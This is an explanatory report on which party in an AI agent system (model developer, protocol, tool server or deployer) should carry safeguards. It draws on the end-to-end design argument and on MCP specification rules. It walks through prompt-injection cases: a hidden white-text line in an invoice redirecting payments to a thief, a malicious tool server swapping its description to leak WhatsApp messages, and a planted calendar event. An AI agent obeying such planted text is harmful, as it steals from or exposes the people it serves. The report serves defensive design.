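# Who should carry the safeguards in AI agent systems: model, protocol, tool or deployer

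## The parts of an agent system and what each can see

An AI agent is software that carries out a task for someone by acting on other systems, such as by searching a mailbox, editing a file, booking a flight or paying a bill. Its core is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model produces only text, so other software has to turn that text into actions. Different companies usually make the different pieces. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, lists five kinds of party that have a role in keeping an agent secure: model developers, deployers, makers of tools and of the software around the model, third parties whose sites the agent visits, and users.

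When an agent does harm, each of these parties can usually point to another that might have prevented it. Much of the argument is about what information each party had beforehand and what it could have blocked.

This report considers four layers of an agent system. The model layer is the trained model together with the safety training and attack classifiers that its developer supplies. The protocol is the shared message format and rules by which agents and tools communicate, usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A tool server is a program that offers an agent actions or data, often in front of a service such as a mailbox or a bank. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent to use and decides which data and tools it gets. Definitions of "deployer" vary. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and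 colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a company in the middle of the chain that adapts a model for a particular purpose, and calls the organisation at the end the user. The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" for the organisation at the end, as does this report.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a joinery firm with eight employees has an AI assistant connected to its mailbox and bank account. At the end of the month, the office manager types "Pay this month's invoices."

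Her sentence goes first to the host, the application that runs the model in a loop, holds its permissions and passes its requests to tools. The host adds standing instructions and a list of the available tools, then sends everything to the model. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reserves the word "agent" for this coordinating wrapper and treats the model provider and the tools as outside services, a useful reminder that the model is only one part of the system. A software company typically writes the host. The firm installs it, connects the mailbox and the bank, and grants the permissions, so in a division between model, protocol, tool and deployer, the host belongs with the deployer. The fit is imperfect because a firm of eight can change only the settings that the vendor exposes. Every later step passes through the host, so it can block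 almost anything. For example, it can withhold the payment tool altogether or hold each payment until the manager clicks to approve it.

The model usually runs on servers operated by its developer or a cloud company. It receives text and returns a proposed action, such as "search the mailbox for invoices received since the first of the month". The developer's safeguards act here. Training can make the model decline a request, and a classifier, a second program that sorts text into harmless and suspicious, can flag the input. But the developer has no list of the firm's suppliers and cannot tell whether the office manager is allowed to spend £20,000, and the model has only the information that the host puts in the text. Reed and colleagues say more generally that developers know their models' limitations and failure modes, but not how customers will use them.

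The host then turns the proposal into a protocol message and sends it to the mailbox's tool server. The message carries the name of a tool and the details of the call, but little or nothing of the reason for it. The protocol itself is a set of rules that its maintainers publish and other people's software may or may not follow, but a company can run a gateway, a program placed between agents and tools that inspects each request and can block it. A gateway can turn away an unknown sender or a forbidden tool, but it has more trouble telling a good payment from a bad one. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) write in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP's risks, that a traditional firewall cannot inspect the intent behind a message and a model's safety filter cannot see what a tool call will go on to do.

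The mail provider or a third party runs the tool server, which receives a search query and a credential but not the conversation. This is by design, since the Model Context Protocol, according to its architecture page, gives each server only the context it needs and leaves the full history with the host. The server can restrict the agent to one folder, or to reading mail without sending it. In this case it returns eleven invoices, including one from a thief.

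The eleventh invoice looks like the rest. Under the total, a line in white type on a white background says that all suppliers have moved to a new payment service and that every payment this month should go to the account below. The host adds the whole invoice, including the white type, to the model's input.

Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool result that a model mistakes for an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this mistake is so hard to rule out. SQL injection is an old attack on databases in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers fixed it by marking which part of a query was data, so that the database could never execute that part. A language model has no such division between data and instructions. It predicts the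 next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

An invoice makes the difficulty worse, because its purpose is to tell the payer where to send money. A model that let nothing in the document affect its behaviour could not pay the bill. In an account of its own defences, Microsoft (2025) says that text is included in a model's input because it might influence the output. The model has to let the invoice influence it only in the ways the manager wants.

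Researchers test agents with nearly this scene. *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of simulated workplaces, includes a banking environment with 11 tools, 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a December bill stored in a text file. One of the attacker's goals is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) describes AgentDojo as a standard framework in recent work on prompt injection.

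Suppose the joinery firm's model fails the test and proposes eleven payments, all to one account. The host can show them to the manager before any go through, and the tools page of the Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. This helps her only if the account number is on the screen and she reads it.

If she approves, the request reaches the payment tool server, which the bank or a payments company runs. The server can check records that the parts upstream may not have, which show whether the firm has paid this account before, how much has gone out today and whether the bank can still recall the transfer. It can refuse, cap or delay the payment. But it never received the invoice or the manager's sentence, so it can't tell a first payment to a new timber merchant from a first payment to a thief, though eleven first payments in a row might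 stand out. The server reports success, the model writes that it has paid the invoices, and the firm discovers the theft weeks later, when its real suppliers ask for their money.

The table sets out who had what. "Model" and "tool server" include the companies that run them.

| Layer | User's purpose | Content | Permissions | Consequences | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The wording of the request, plus any background the host adds | All text the host sends, planted text included | Only as the text describes them | Only what tools report back | Refusing, warning or asking; flagging suspicious text |
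| Protocol (with a gateway, if there is one) | Almost none | Individual messages, without the reason for them | Credentials, where the parties use them | Success or error reports | Message format and identity checks; with a gateway, rules on each request |
| Tool server | None beyond the call itself | Its own data and the details of the call | Exactly what the credential allows | The direct effect of its own action | Caps, approved payees, delays, sometimes reversal |
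| Deployer (with the host) | Fullest | Everything in the host's records, though rarely as it happens | Grants them | Fullest, but often late | Which tools and data to connect; approvals; whether to use an agent at all |

No row of the table is full. Reed and colleagues find the same in AI supply chains generally, where no single actor has a complete picture of how the system works. They draw on the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that it makes sense to hold a party accountable only if it both knows of a risk and can control it. In the invoice case, the party that knows of a risk is often not the one that can control it.

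### Guarantees and good odds

A safeguard is any measure that prevents, limits, detects or reverses a harmful action by an agent system. Microsoft sorts safeguards by whether they come with a guarantee. A deterministic safeguard is a rule enforced by ordinary software, which gives the same result for the same request whatever text the model has received. For example, the joinery firm might block any payment above £500 to an account that is not on its supplier list. White type on an invoice would not affect that rule. However, the rule would also block a legitimate first payment above £500 to a new merchant, and it would allow a £499 payment to a thief.

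A probabilistic safeguard, such as trained refusal or a classifier that looks for planted instructions, works most of the time. It can catch an attack that no rule covers, but it can also miss a slightly reworded version of an attack it caught before. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they exist, but adds that detecting prompt injection deterministically is still an open research problem. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, find neither kind sufficient alone, because fixed rules lack context and can make an agent useless, while a model's judgement can be manipulated.

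Choosing the kind of safeguard does not settle who should run it. The Frontier Model Forum's brief leans towards probabilistic safeguards at the model and guarantees everywhere else, since it describes conventional deterministic controls as well suited to tool access and to the environment in which the agent runs. But probabilistic safeguards can also run outside the model. For example, a deployer can run a classifier over incoming mail, and a bank's fraud detection may rest on probabilities.

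### Four sources of harm

The thief is an outsider who has no access to the firm's systems and reaches the agent only through text it has to process.

A tool can be the source instead. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious tool server to an agent that also had a trusted server for WhatsApp, the messaging service. Tool servers supply descriptions of their tools, which the model receives as part of its input. The malicious server offered a harmless description at installation, then replaced it after its second use with one that led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. A tool can also do damage without malicious intent. For example, a payment server that reports an error after the money has gone can lead to a second payment.

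The user may also have bad aims. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical insider who asks an agent to install a security patch on every machine and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, and does. In the joinery firm, this would be a bookkeeper who asks the assistant to pay an invoice from a company he secretly owns. The request contains no planted text and comes from someone entitled to make it.

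Finally, an agent can make a mistake on its own. Díaz and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to "email Mike about the project update", picks the wrong Mike and sends him confidential material. The joinery firm's assistant might pay a supplier twice because the mailbox holds both an invoice and a reminder.

These cases call for different safeguards. A filter for planted instructions does nothing about the bookkeeper or the duplicate payment. A cap on payments limits the loss in all four cases but does not prevent losses below the cap. The cases can also overlap. Gaire and colleagues point out that a planted document can lead a model to mistakenly treat a destructive action as authorised, which makes the same event both an attack and an error. Some disagreement about who should carry the safeguards comes from people having different harms in mind. The Frontier Model Forum's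 brief, for example, concentrates on attacks against agents in benign use and sets aside people who use agents as weapons.

### Doing the work, answering for it, paying for it

The debate needs to separate several meanings of "responsible". Project managers have long separated two of them. UCSF's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)*, a university's guide to a common planning table, defines the responsible person as the one who does the work and the accountable person as the one who ultimately answers for it. The *Glossary* from the UK's Government Project Delivery adds that a responsible person answers to an accountable one, who may be the same person. In an agent system, the accountable party is the only one that must answer for a component or activity, whoever carries out the work. Usage varies, however. CoSAI's *Who’s Responsible When AI Goes Wrong*, from an industry coalition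 on AI security, describes a framework that maps accountability by naming exactly one "responsible" party for each component.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and it can fall on yet another party. In the joinery firm, an engineer at the software vendor may maintain the check on new payees, the firm's owner may be accountable for what leaves the account, and a court or a contract may make the bank bear the loss. Using an agent does not automatically make its user liable for everything it does. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a human agent or a machine depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took against them.

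Even when the roles are clearly defined, it can be hard to find out which part failed. The Australian Signals Directorate describes several agents that approve payments together, each with a narrow task. When a payment goes wrong, the records are fragmented, and the error may lie in any of the agents or in how they were connected.

### The question and the rival answers

Which party should have to build the safeguard against a given harm, keep it working and answer for its absence? One view favours the protocol or the network path, because requests from many different agents cross it and a single rule there can cover them all. Another favours the model, because it receives both the user's purpose and the text of the invoice; *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some risks, such as the generation of prohibited content, are handled more reliably there than by every downstream builder separately.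 A third would put the limits in tools and the services behind them, because they are the last place to check a payment before the money moves. A fourth favours the deployer, because it chose the tools, granted the permissions and knows what the business is for. Others doubt that any one layer should bear the whole responsibility and want the parties to divide the duties in writing beforehand, as cloud providers and their customers do. Several of these positions draw on an older argument from network design about whether a check belongs in the middle of a system or at its ends.

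## The end-to-end argument: put the check where the knowledge is

That older argument comes from a paper about computer networks. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) asked which jobs a network should do for the programs that use it. They found that certain functions can work completely and correctly "only with the knowledge and help of the application standing at the end points". A network can supply a partial version, which may save time, but the application must still do the complete job. Designers had reasoned this way for years before Saltzer and colleagues named it the end-to-end argument.

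### A careful file transfer

Their main example is a file that has to get from the disk of computer A to the disk of computer B without damage. A program on A reads the file, the network carries it across in small pieces called packets, and a program on B writes it to the other disk. Saltzer and colleagues list five threats:

- The disk at A returns wrong data.
- The software on either computer makes a mistake while copying the file.
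- The processor or memory of either computer has a brief fault.
- The network drops, changes or duplicates a packet.
- Either computer crashes partway through.

Saltzer and colleagues prefer a check at the end of the transfer to strengthening every step. Strengthening every step would require correct programs from many people, some of whom have never heard of this file transfer, and doing everything three times is wasteful when failures are rare. In the end check, computer A stores a checksum with the file, a number computed from the contents that will almost certainly change if the contents do. After B writes the file, it reads it back from its own disk, recomputes the checksum and sends the result to A. If the two numbers match, A declares the transfer complete; otherwise, the transfer starts again.

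If the network's operator offers perfect delivery, lost and altered packets are no longer a threat, but the other four threats remain. The transfer program still needs its final checksum, which would have caught the network's errors too. Perfect delivery saves some retries, but it doesn't affect whether the file that A finally accepts is correct.

Saltzer and colleagues add a real case from MIT, where gateways joined several local networks. (A gateway here is a computer that passes packets between networks, not a program that inspects an agent's requests.) Each packet had a checksum on every hop between gateways. Application programmers knew this and assumed that the network was delivering their data reliably. But nothing protected a packet while it was in a gateway's memory, and one gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. Because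 the swaps happened between hops, the checksums did not detect them.

Many source files of an operating system crossed this gateway repeatedly. At that error rate, a file of 50,000 bytes has about a 5% chance of damage on each trip and about a 63% chance over twenty trips. Some of the files became corrupted, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings. The checksum on each hop worked as intended, but the programmers had relied on it and left out a check they still needed. A deployer makes the same mistake by skipping a check on new payees because the developer has trained the model to resist prompt injection.

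### What a partial check is good for

Reliability in the network is still useful. Suppose the network loses one packet in a hundred, at random, and the only remedy is to send the whole file again. A file of 100 packets arrives whole with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so it needs 2.7 tries on average. A file of 1,000 packets arrives whole about 0.004% of the time, so it needs about 23,000 tries, or 23 million packets. Resending only the lost packets would bring the total for that file down to about 1,010 packets.

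The early check can be imperfect. If it cuts the loss rate to one packet in 100,000, the larger file arrives whole 99% of the time, and the final checksum catches the remaining failures. Saltzer and colleagues therefore treat reliability below the application as a question of performance. Their argument does not settle who should do the early check. The network can do it once for everybody, but this adds overhead for applications that don't need it, and the network may lack the information to do it efficiently. Moors (2002), in *A critical review of “End-to-end arguments in system design”*, points out that Saltzer and colleagues later turned this concern into a condition that a layer should provide a function only if all its users need it. A £500 limit on payments to unfamiliar accounts might suit the joinery firm and ruin a wholesaler, so a protocol that imposed the limit on everyone would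 fail that condition.

The paper applies the same reasoning to other functions, two of which matter for payments. The ARPANET, the research network that preceded the Internet, notified the sender whenever it had delivered a message. This was little help to applications, because a program can receive a message and then crash before acting on it. The sender needs the receiving program itself to reply that it did or did not act. Even that reply may not be enough for an agent, because a payment server can truthfully report that it sent a payment that went to the wrong account. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) holds that verification has to compare the observed state with what the user delegated, and that asking the same model whether it succeeded is not enough.

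Duplicate messages are a similar case. A network can discard a packet it has accidentally sent twice. But if a program gets no answer and repeats its request, the network treats the repeat as a new message, and only the application can detect the duplicate. When the joinery firm's assistant pays both an invoice and the reminder for it, each payment request is a valid message.

Encryption brings a different kind of exception. Saltzer and colleagues argue that applications should encrypt their own data. If the network does it instead, the application has to trust the network with the keys, the data is exposed between the network and the receiving program, and the application still has to check who sent it. But they accept that a network may also need to encrypt everything automatically, in case a misbehaving user or program deliberately transmits information that should stay inside. This safeguard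 restrains the application rather than serving it, so it makes no sense to leave it to the application.

An agent that has taken in a planted instruction is much like that misbehaving program, so this short passage is more relevant to agents than most of the paper. But the comparison holds only for some safeguards. Encryption by the network can be very crude. Saltzer and colleagues note that every computer could share a single key, because the network can scramble a message without interpreting it. A rule that no agent may contact an unknown address is similarly crude, but a rule that distinguishes a thief's account from a timber merchant's needs the knowledge that the rest of the paper locates at the ends.

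### Ends that do not trust each other

In the file transfer, both ends want the file to arrive, but by the turn of the century that kind of shared aim no longer described the Internet well. Blumenthal and Clark (2001) observed in *Rethinking the design of the Internet* that spam, attacks and fraud gave people less and less reason to trust whoever was at the other end, and that this created pressure for more mechanisms in the centre of the network. Earlier proposals for functions in the network were meant to help an application, whereas firewalls and filters were often meant to block one.

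Blumenthal and Clark did not think this refuted the argument. It had always concerned functions that the ends could perform correctly, so it never applied to functions that only the network can perform. They still wanted to keep the network's core simple, because a general network lets people introduce applications that its designers did not foresee.

*The Rise of the Middle and the Future of End-to-End* (Kempf and Austein, 2004), a statement from the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the Internet's technical design, describes the lack of trust between users as perhaps the most important change of the previous fifteen years. It argues that adding cryptography to a finished protocol is not enough, and that designers should first work out which parts of a system trust each other and draw boundaries around them. A service inside the network can then be consistent with the end-to-end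 argument, provided that the endpoints know about it and take part wherever the service requires this. The resulting application has several pieces, and the argument applies to each connection between them. In the joinery firm's system, that would mean applying the argument separately to the host's connections to the model, the mailbox and the bank.

*The end-to-end argument and application design* (Clark and Blumenthal, 2011) is the most thorough revision of the argument. It proposes replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust". A function belongs with an application "standing at a point where it can be trusted to do its job", and the people whose purposes the system serves decide where that is. Under this version, a spam filter at a mail provider doesn't violate the argument, because the recipient has delegated the filtering. The provider may also filter better than the recipient could,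 since it can compare mail sent to many people.

Email shows what happens when such trust fails. The original design had no end-to-end confirmation of delivery, and it worked because mail server operators took great care at each step. Clark and Blumenthal tell of a volunteer in Africa whose mail server often crashed or lost messages. Users there rebuilt the end-to-end check by hand, putting sequence numbers in their subject lines and confirming them by reply. They had no other server to switch to, and Clark and Blumenthal stress that delegation depends on having such a choice. Employees who have to use their company's systems have no control over those systems, whether they trust them or not.

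David Reed, one of the 1984 paper's three authors, revisited the argument in a mailing-list message, *end to end arguments in systems design* (Reed, 2007). He wrote that the paper dealt with a binary choice between putting a function inside the shared network or outside it, and that the design problem had since become where in the entire connected system to put each function. This question is closer to the one about agents, but it loses much of the original argument's simplicity.

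The end-to-end argument also allows for knowledge that exists only between the endpoints. Moors uses congestion as an example. Too much traffic from many computers can clog a network, but each computer can detect only its own lost packets and has a selfish reason to keep sending. Moors therefore argues that the network should control congestion itself.

In *Death by AI*, Falco (2020) extends this reasoning to self-driving cars, drones and energy systems in cities. Saltzer and colleagues allow functions in the network as performance enhancements, and Falco counts safety as one. Because many companies build and run these systems, he proposes putting a baseline of safety in a dedicated network they share, separate from the Internet. For example, a car might allow two seconds for a warning that a dog is in the road when network congestion is delaying messages by three. The network could report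 the delay to the car so that the car slows down. It could also detect that a parking application has offered one space to two cars, or disconnect a faulty street light after the other devices vote to remove it.

"Performance enhancement" is an awkward label for this because, in the 1984 paper, an enhancement saves retries that the ends could make anyway, and a car can't undo a collision by trying again. Falco's better justification is that the network can have information about delays and conflicting commands that no single car has. It is unknown whether the functions are worth adding. Falco offers them for discussion and leaves their costs and benefits to later work.

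An equivalent case for agents would be forty firms' agents about to pay the same new account on the same morning. Each firm would see only one plausible invoice, but a gateway handling requests from all forty could detect the pattern.

### Which part of an agent system is the end?

Saltzer and colleagues warn that identifying the ends takes care. In a phone call, the ends are the two people, not the telephones. If a few packets go missing, one person can ask the other to repeat the sentence, so the network should not delay the conversation to repair them. If the caller leaves a recorded message instead, the listener has no one to ask, and a short delay to repair the packets does no harm. The argument therefore leads to different designs for the same voice on the same network. Similarly, there is more reason to build checks into the lower layers when an agent pays invoices overnight than when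 the office manager is watching and can question a payment.

Several parts of an agent system could count as the end. The model is an obvious candidate, since it receives both the manager's request and the text of the invoice. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as the endpoint, finds that an agent open to manipulation cannot reliably block its own leaks, and so uses the end-to-end argument to favour enforcement in the network. This reverses the argument's best-known use, which is to move functions out of the network. But Saltzer and colleagues made the knowledge at the end a necessary condition for performing the function. If the party with that knowledge is unreliable, it doesn't follow that a party without it can do the job, and the network would still have to get the knowledge from somewhere.

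It may make more sense to treat the model as part of the channel. The manager's sentence goes in and a payment request comes out, possibly corrupted on the way. The host is then the endpoint. In a blog post, Brooker (2026) describes such an arrangement as a box, a deterministic layer outside the agent that limits which tools it can call and how it can use them. On this view, a model's safety training is like resending lost packets, because it reduces how often the outer check has to catch something. That reduction matters a good deal, since an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time, if its errors are independent.

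Against an attacker, however, they are not independent. Packets get lost at random, whereas a thief can rewrite the white text on an invoice until it works and then send it to every firm that uses the same model. A low error rate on ordinary invoices is therefore weak evidence of how the model will handle malicious ones. Kempf and Austein likewise complained that the original argument mostly did not address deliberate attacks.

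The services behind the tools can also count as ends. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) calls mail, calendars and payment services "execution endpoints" because an agent's actions take effect there. If the bank is the end, the argument implies that the check belongs at the bank and that everything the host and model do beforehand is an optional improvement. That would be a strange conclusion for the joinery firm, because its bank has no list of what the firm bought this month.

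Moors's rule is that the end is usually the uppermost entity in the system, such as a human user. Here, that would be the office manager or her firm. She may remember whether anyone ordered timber. But Moors adds that designers generally don't want to make a person solely responsible for menial checking. The manager also depends on software to show her what she is approving. Clark and Blumenthal consider a user's inability to trust her own computer the most corrosive problem for the end-to-end argument. They argue that a trustworthy path has to reach the person, so that the screen shows what the service meant to put there. An approval screen fails this test if the model writes the summary, because the text that misled the model about the payment can also mislead it about the summary. The account number on the screen should come straight from the payment request.

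The file transfer has two ends, which the search for a single end overlooks. Computer B can report what is on its disk, but only A has the original checksum to compare it with. For a payment, the nearest equivalent would be ordinary software that compares the account and amount the bank is about to act on with the firm's own records, without going through the model. O'Reilly's *beyond prompt injection* describes a similar gate for approving invoices. The model may extract an amount from an email, but the gate checks it against a limit, the vendor registry and the balance in the system of record. The gate is useful because it has access to those records, and it could run in the host, in a gateway or in front of the bank.

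The analogy is still imperfect. A failed file transfer can be repeated, so the checksum can come after the data has moved. Saltzer and colleagues also mention bank audits, which find withdrawals from the wrong account afterwards. An audit at the joinery firm would also find the theft, but by then the thief may have emptied the account. For irreversible payments, the comparison has to happen before the money moves.

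The instruction "Pay this month's invoices" also has no equivalent of a checksum. The vendor registry can show that an account belongs to a known supplier, but not that the supplier delivered the timber. A bookkeeper who can add his own company to the registry will pass the check every time. Clark and Blumenthal describe the same weakness in the file transfer, where a computer that deliberately corrupts a file can still send back the checksum of the correct version. A check is reliable only for the failures its designer had in mind, and it always depends on some part of the system being trustworthy.

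### Correctness and blame

Saltzer and colleagues made a claim about where a function can work correctly. Readers can easily mistake it for a claim about who is at fault when the function is missing, or for a general preference for one part of a system. Slides from Cisco (2001) distinguish a technical concept of end-to-end, in which the edge must do what the middle cannot do well, from a moral one: "Network bad. Endpoints good". The file transfer example supports only the technical concept.

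In the MIT case, the gateway damaged the files, and the programmers could have detected the damage. The end-to-end argument explains why they needed their own check. It does not establish that they deserved more blame than whoever maintained the gateway. Blame might depend on what the network's operators had told the programmers.

Moors notes that end-to-end checks often show that something is wrong without showing which component to replace. If the checksums differ, the fault may lie in a disk, in memory or in the network. Similarly, a check that blocked the payment to the thief would protect the money whether the model, the host or a tool server had gone wrong, but finding out which one had failed would require records from each.

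Responsibility can also determine where the safeguard goes. Moors gives the example of armed forces that buy commercial computers but do not trust them to keep secrets, so they encrypt the links between the computers. The armed forces are responsible for secrecy, so they put the safeguard in a place they control, even though a purely technical reading of the end-to-end argument would put it in the computers.

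Blumenthal and Clark offer a further reason for choosing who carries a safeguard, which has little to do with knowledge. They write that it may be easier to impose enforceable rules on a bank than on its customer, because banks last a long time and already face regulation and audits. This could justify requiring a bank to check payments even if the customer can better recognise a false invoice.

For the joinery firm, the end-to-end argument supports the fairly narrow conclusion that the software vendor and the bank cannot fully check payees without the firm's knowledge of its suppliers. It does not follow that the firm should bear the loss, particularly if its vendor never provided a place to enter a supplier list. And when a protocol's designers leave a check to the ends for sound technical reasons, someone at the ends still has to build it.

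## What current protocol specifications require and what they leave open

A protocol's specification is the document that developers follow so that their programs can work together. It also records what the protocol's designers have left to the programs at either end. Under a convention that Internet engineers have used since 1997, MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks a free choice. The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopts this convention, but the words have their formal meaning only when they appear in capitals.

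Nobody polices compliance with a protocol specification, and some violations are easier to notice than others. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires a server to reject any request that omits its protocol version, so a developer who leaves it out learns of the mistake at once. A server that never checks its inputs can still exchange messages normally, so that fault may go unnoticed for years.

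MCP versions are named by date. The first appeared in November 2024, and the 28 July 2026 version replaced the one from 25 November 2025. According to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), its main development kits, which are ready-made code for building hosts and servers, are downloaded close to half a billion times a month.

### Consent in lower case

The overview contains MCP's strongest wording on consent. Hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", and users must both consent to and understand every operation. But each "must" is in lower case, so under the overview's own rules it has no formal force. The guidelines that follow state that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and recommend, in capitals, that developers build consent into their applications.

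The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol introduced changes such as self-contained requests, but its overview still contains that sentence, and its other pages divide the work in the same way. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that hosts ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, but says the protocol does not require any particular way of involving the user. A host that pays all eleven invoices without asking the office manager ignores several recommendations but still conforms to MCP.

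The specification is right that the protocol cannot enforce consent. The payment server receives the same message whether the manager read the account number, clicked without looking or was away. Making consent a capitalised MUST would change which hosts conform, but no other party could tell from the message whether a host had complied.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a mandatory consent rule for connections made through certain tool servers. These servers are proxies that access another company's service under a single identity for all their clients. The service may remember, through a cookie in the user's browser, that she has already approved the proxy. MCP's *Security Best Practices* explains that a malicious client can exploit this to gain access without a new approval. The attack is called a confused deputy, because a program with legitimate authority uses it for the wrong party.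 MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires such a proxy to obtain the user's consent for each new client that registers with it. This helps keep a stranger's program out of the user's accounts, but it doesn't govern what her own assistant does once she has connected it.

A tool server can also ask for confirmation itself. It answers a call with a request for more input, and the host repeats the call with the user's answer attached. The bank's server could use this to ask the manager whether she recognises a new payee. One form of the request sends her to a page in her browser, and the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced it lists payments and passwords as examples of what should bypass the client. A page from the bank would provide the trustworthy path to the user that Clark and Blumenthal wanted, since the model would not write it. But the protocol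 allows servers to ask without requiring it, and forbids them to use the browser form with a host that does not support it.

### Checks on content and on tools

MCP sets stricter formal requirements for tool servers than for hosts. Under its rules for tools, servers MUST validate all inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Clients, the connectors inside a host, SHOULD check results before passing them to the model.

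The rules do not define "sanitise". Programmers usually use the word to mean removing characters that another program would execute as code, and the white line on the thief's invoice contains none. It is an ordinary English sentence in a document the mailbox's owner asked for, and a mail server that deleted sentences about payment would damage legitimate invoices too. A mail provider could reasonably conclude that returning the invoice intact met the requirement. The host is better placed to check the result because it has the manager's request, but the rules only recommend that it do so.

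Servers can attach annotations to their tools that hint at how each tool behaves, such as whether it only reads data or can also delete it. Clients MUST treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The specification does not define a trusted server, and the Model Context Protocol project's Security Interest Group still lists among its topics how to establish that a server is what it claims to be.

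The July version also forbids a server from varying its set of tools as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. The malicious server in the NSA's WhatsApp example, which swapped a tool's description after its second use, would arguably break this rule, but someone who builds a server to steal messages will ignore it. The host could defend against the swap by comparing each description with the one the user approved, but the rules for tools do not require it to.

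Rules for individual servers also fail to cover risks that arise when servers are combined. In a post on annotations, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes how researchers planted text in a calendar event and used it to reach an agent that could also run code. The calendar server was not at fault. The post concludes that the risk profile "is a property of the session, not of any single server". Servers cannot see into one another, so the host is the only program with information about which servers a user has combined.

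### Optional authorisation, strict rules inside

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation OPTIONAL, as *Authorization* (2025) did. It recommends its rules for servers that hosts reach over the web. A server that the host starts as a program on the same computer SHOULD NOT follow them and instead gets its credentials from the computer's settings.

MCP's designers could have made valid credentials mandatory for every web server, because a server can check whether a request carries one. They chose not to, and they had a decent reason, since a weather service open to anyone doesn't need to identify its users.

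A developer who does opt in must follow strict rules based on OAuth, which lets one website use a person's account at another without learning the password. The user logs in at an authorisation server, which issues an access token, a string of characters that the host attaches to each request. The tool server MUST check that the token was issued for it, so the server at the firm's bank would reject a token for the firm's mailbox. The tool server also MUST NOT pass the token on to another service.

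The July version adds a defence against mix-up attacks. Suppose the firm's assistant deals with two authorisation servers, the bank's and one that a criminal runs behind a harmless-looking tool. When the manager logs in at the bank, her browser returns with a short code, which the assistant exchanges for a token. The criminal tries to get the assistant to send the bank's code to the criminal's server instead. To prevent this, before the assistant opens the browser, it has to record which server it expects to hear from. If the answer names its issuer, the assistant MUST compare that name with the recorded one character by character and stop if they differ.

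The specification recommends (SHOULD) but does not require that authorisation servers include their name, which weakens the check. If a server omits its name and has not advertised that it sends one, the assistant proceeds without the check. The firm is therefore fully protected only if its bank's server sends the name. The maintainers expect a later version to make this mandatory.

A related rule in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) changelog binds a client's own credentials to the authorisation server that issued them. Clients MUST store the credentials under that issuer's identifier, MUST NOT use them with any other authorisation server, and MUST register again if a tool server changes its authorisation server. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body responsible for MCP, says both changes make it less likely that one service will mistakenly accept what another issued.

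Anyone who skips authorisation has few other safeguards. Requests can include the client's name and version, but the sender supplies these itself, and developers SHOULD NOT rely on them for security.

These measures control which program may call which service. They don't prevent the payment to the thief, because the firm's own assistant makes that call with a valid token.

The rules on how much a token allows are looser. Clients SHOULD request only the permissions they need. If the bank's server refuses a request because a permission is missing, the assistant SHOULD ask for that permission along with all those it previously requested from that server. So an assistant that started by reading balances and once needed to send a payment can keep sending payments. MCP has no step for giving a permission back.

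The authorisation rules also contain no procedure for cancelling a stolen token, and the standards they list do not include OAuth's revocation standard. Authorisation servers SHOULD issue short-lived tokens and tool servers MUST refuse expired or invalid ones, so a stolen token may soon stop working without anyone cancelling it. The joinery firm can cut off the assistant at once only if its bank or software vendor has chosen to provide a button for that.

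An optional extension lets larger organisations move consent from individual employees to an administrator. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes how the administrator authorises a connector once and employees inherit access through their existing groups. Employees avoid a series of login screens, but the administrator who agreed to the connection may never use the agent.

### What went with the sessions

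The largest change in July 2026 was the removal of sessions. Previously, a client and server began with a handshake, after which the server could issue a session ID for the client to include in later requests. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a server that uses this ID to look up a customer's shopping cart. A company running many copies of its server had to send each customer back to the same copy or give all the copies shared storage. Now every request carries the information needed to process it, so any copy can answer.

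A server that has to keep information between calls returns a handle, an ordinary piece of text that the model repeats in later calls. The bank's server might use "batch-0417" for a group of payments. The guidance on tools describes a handle as a name that confers no rights, and advises servers to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use it. If the bank's developer leaves out this check, another customer could try "batch-0418" and alter someone else's payments. Without authorisation, anyone who has a handle can use it, so the guidance recommends long, random handles that expire. All this advice is in a note that the specification labels non-normative, meaning that developers are not required to follow it.

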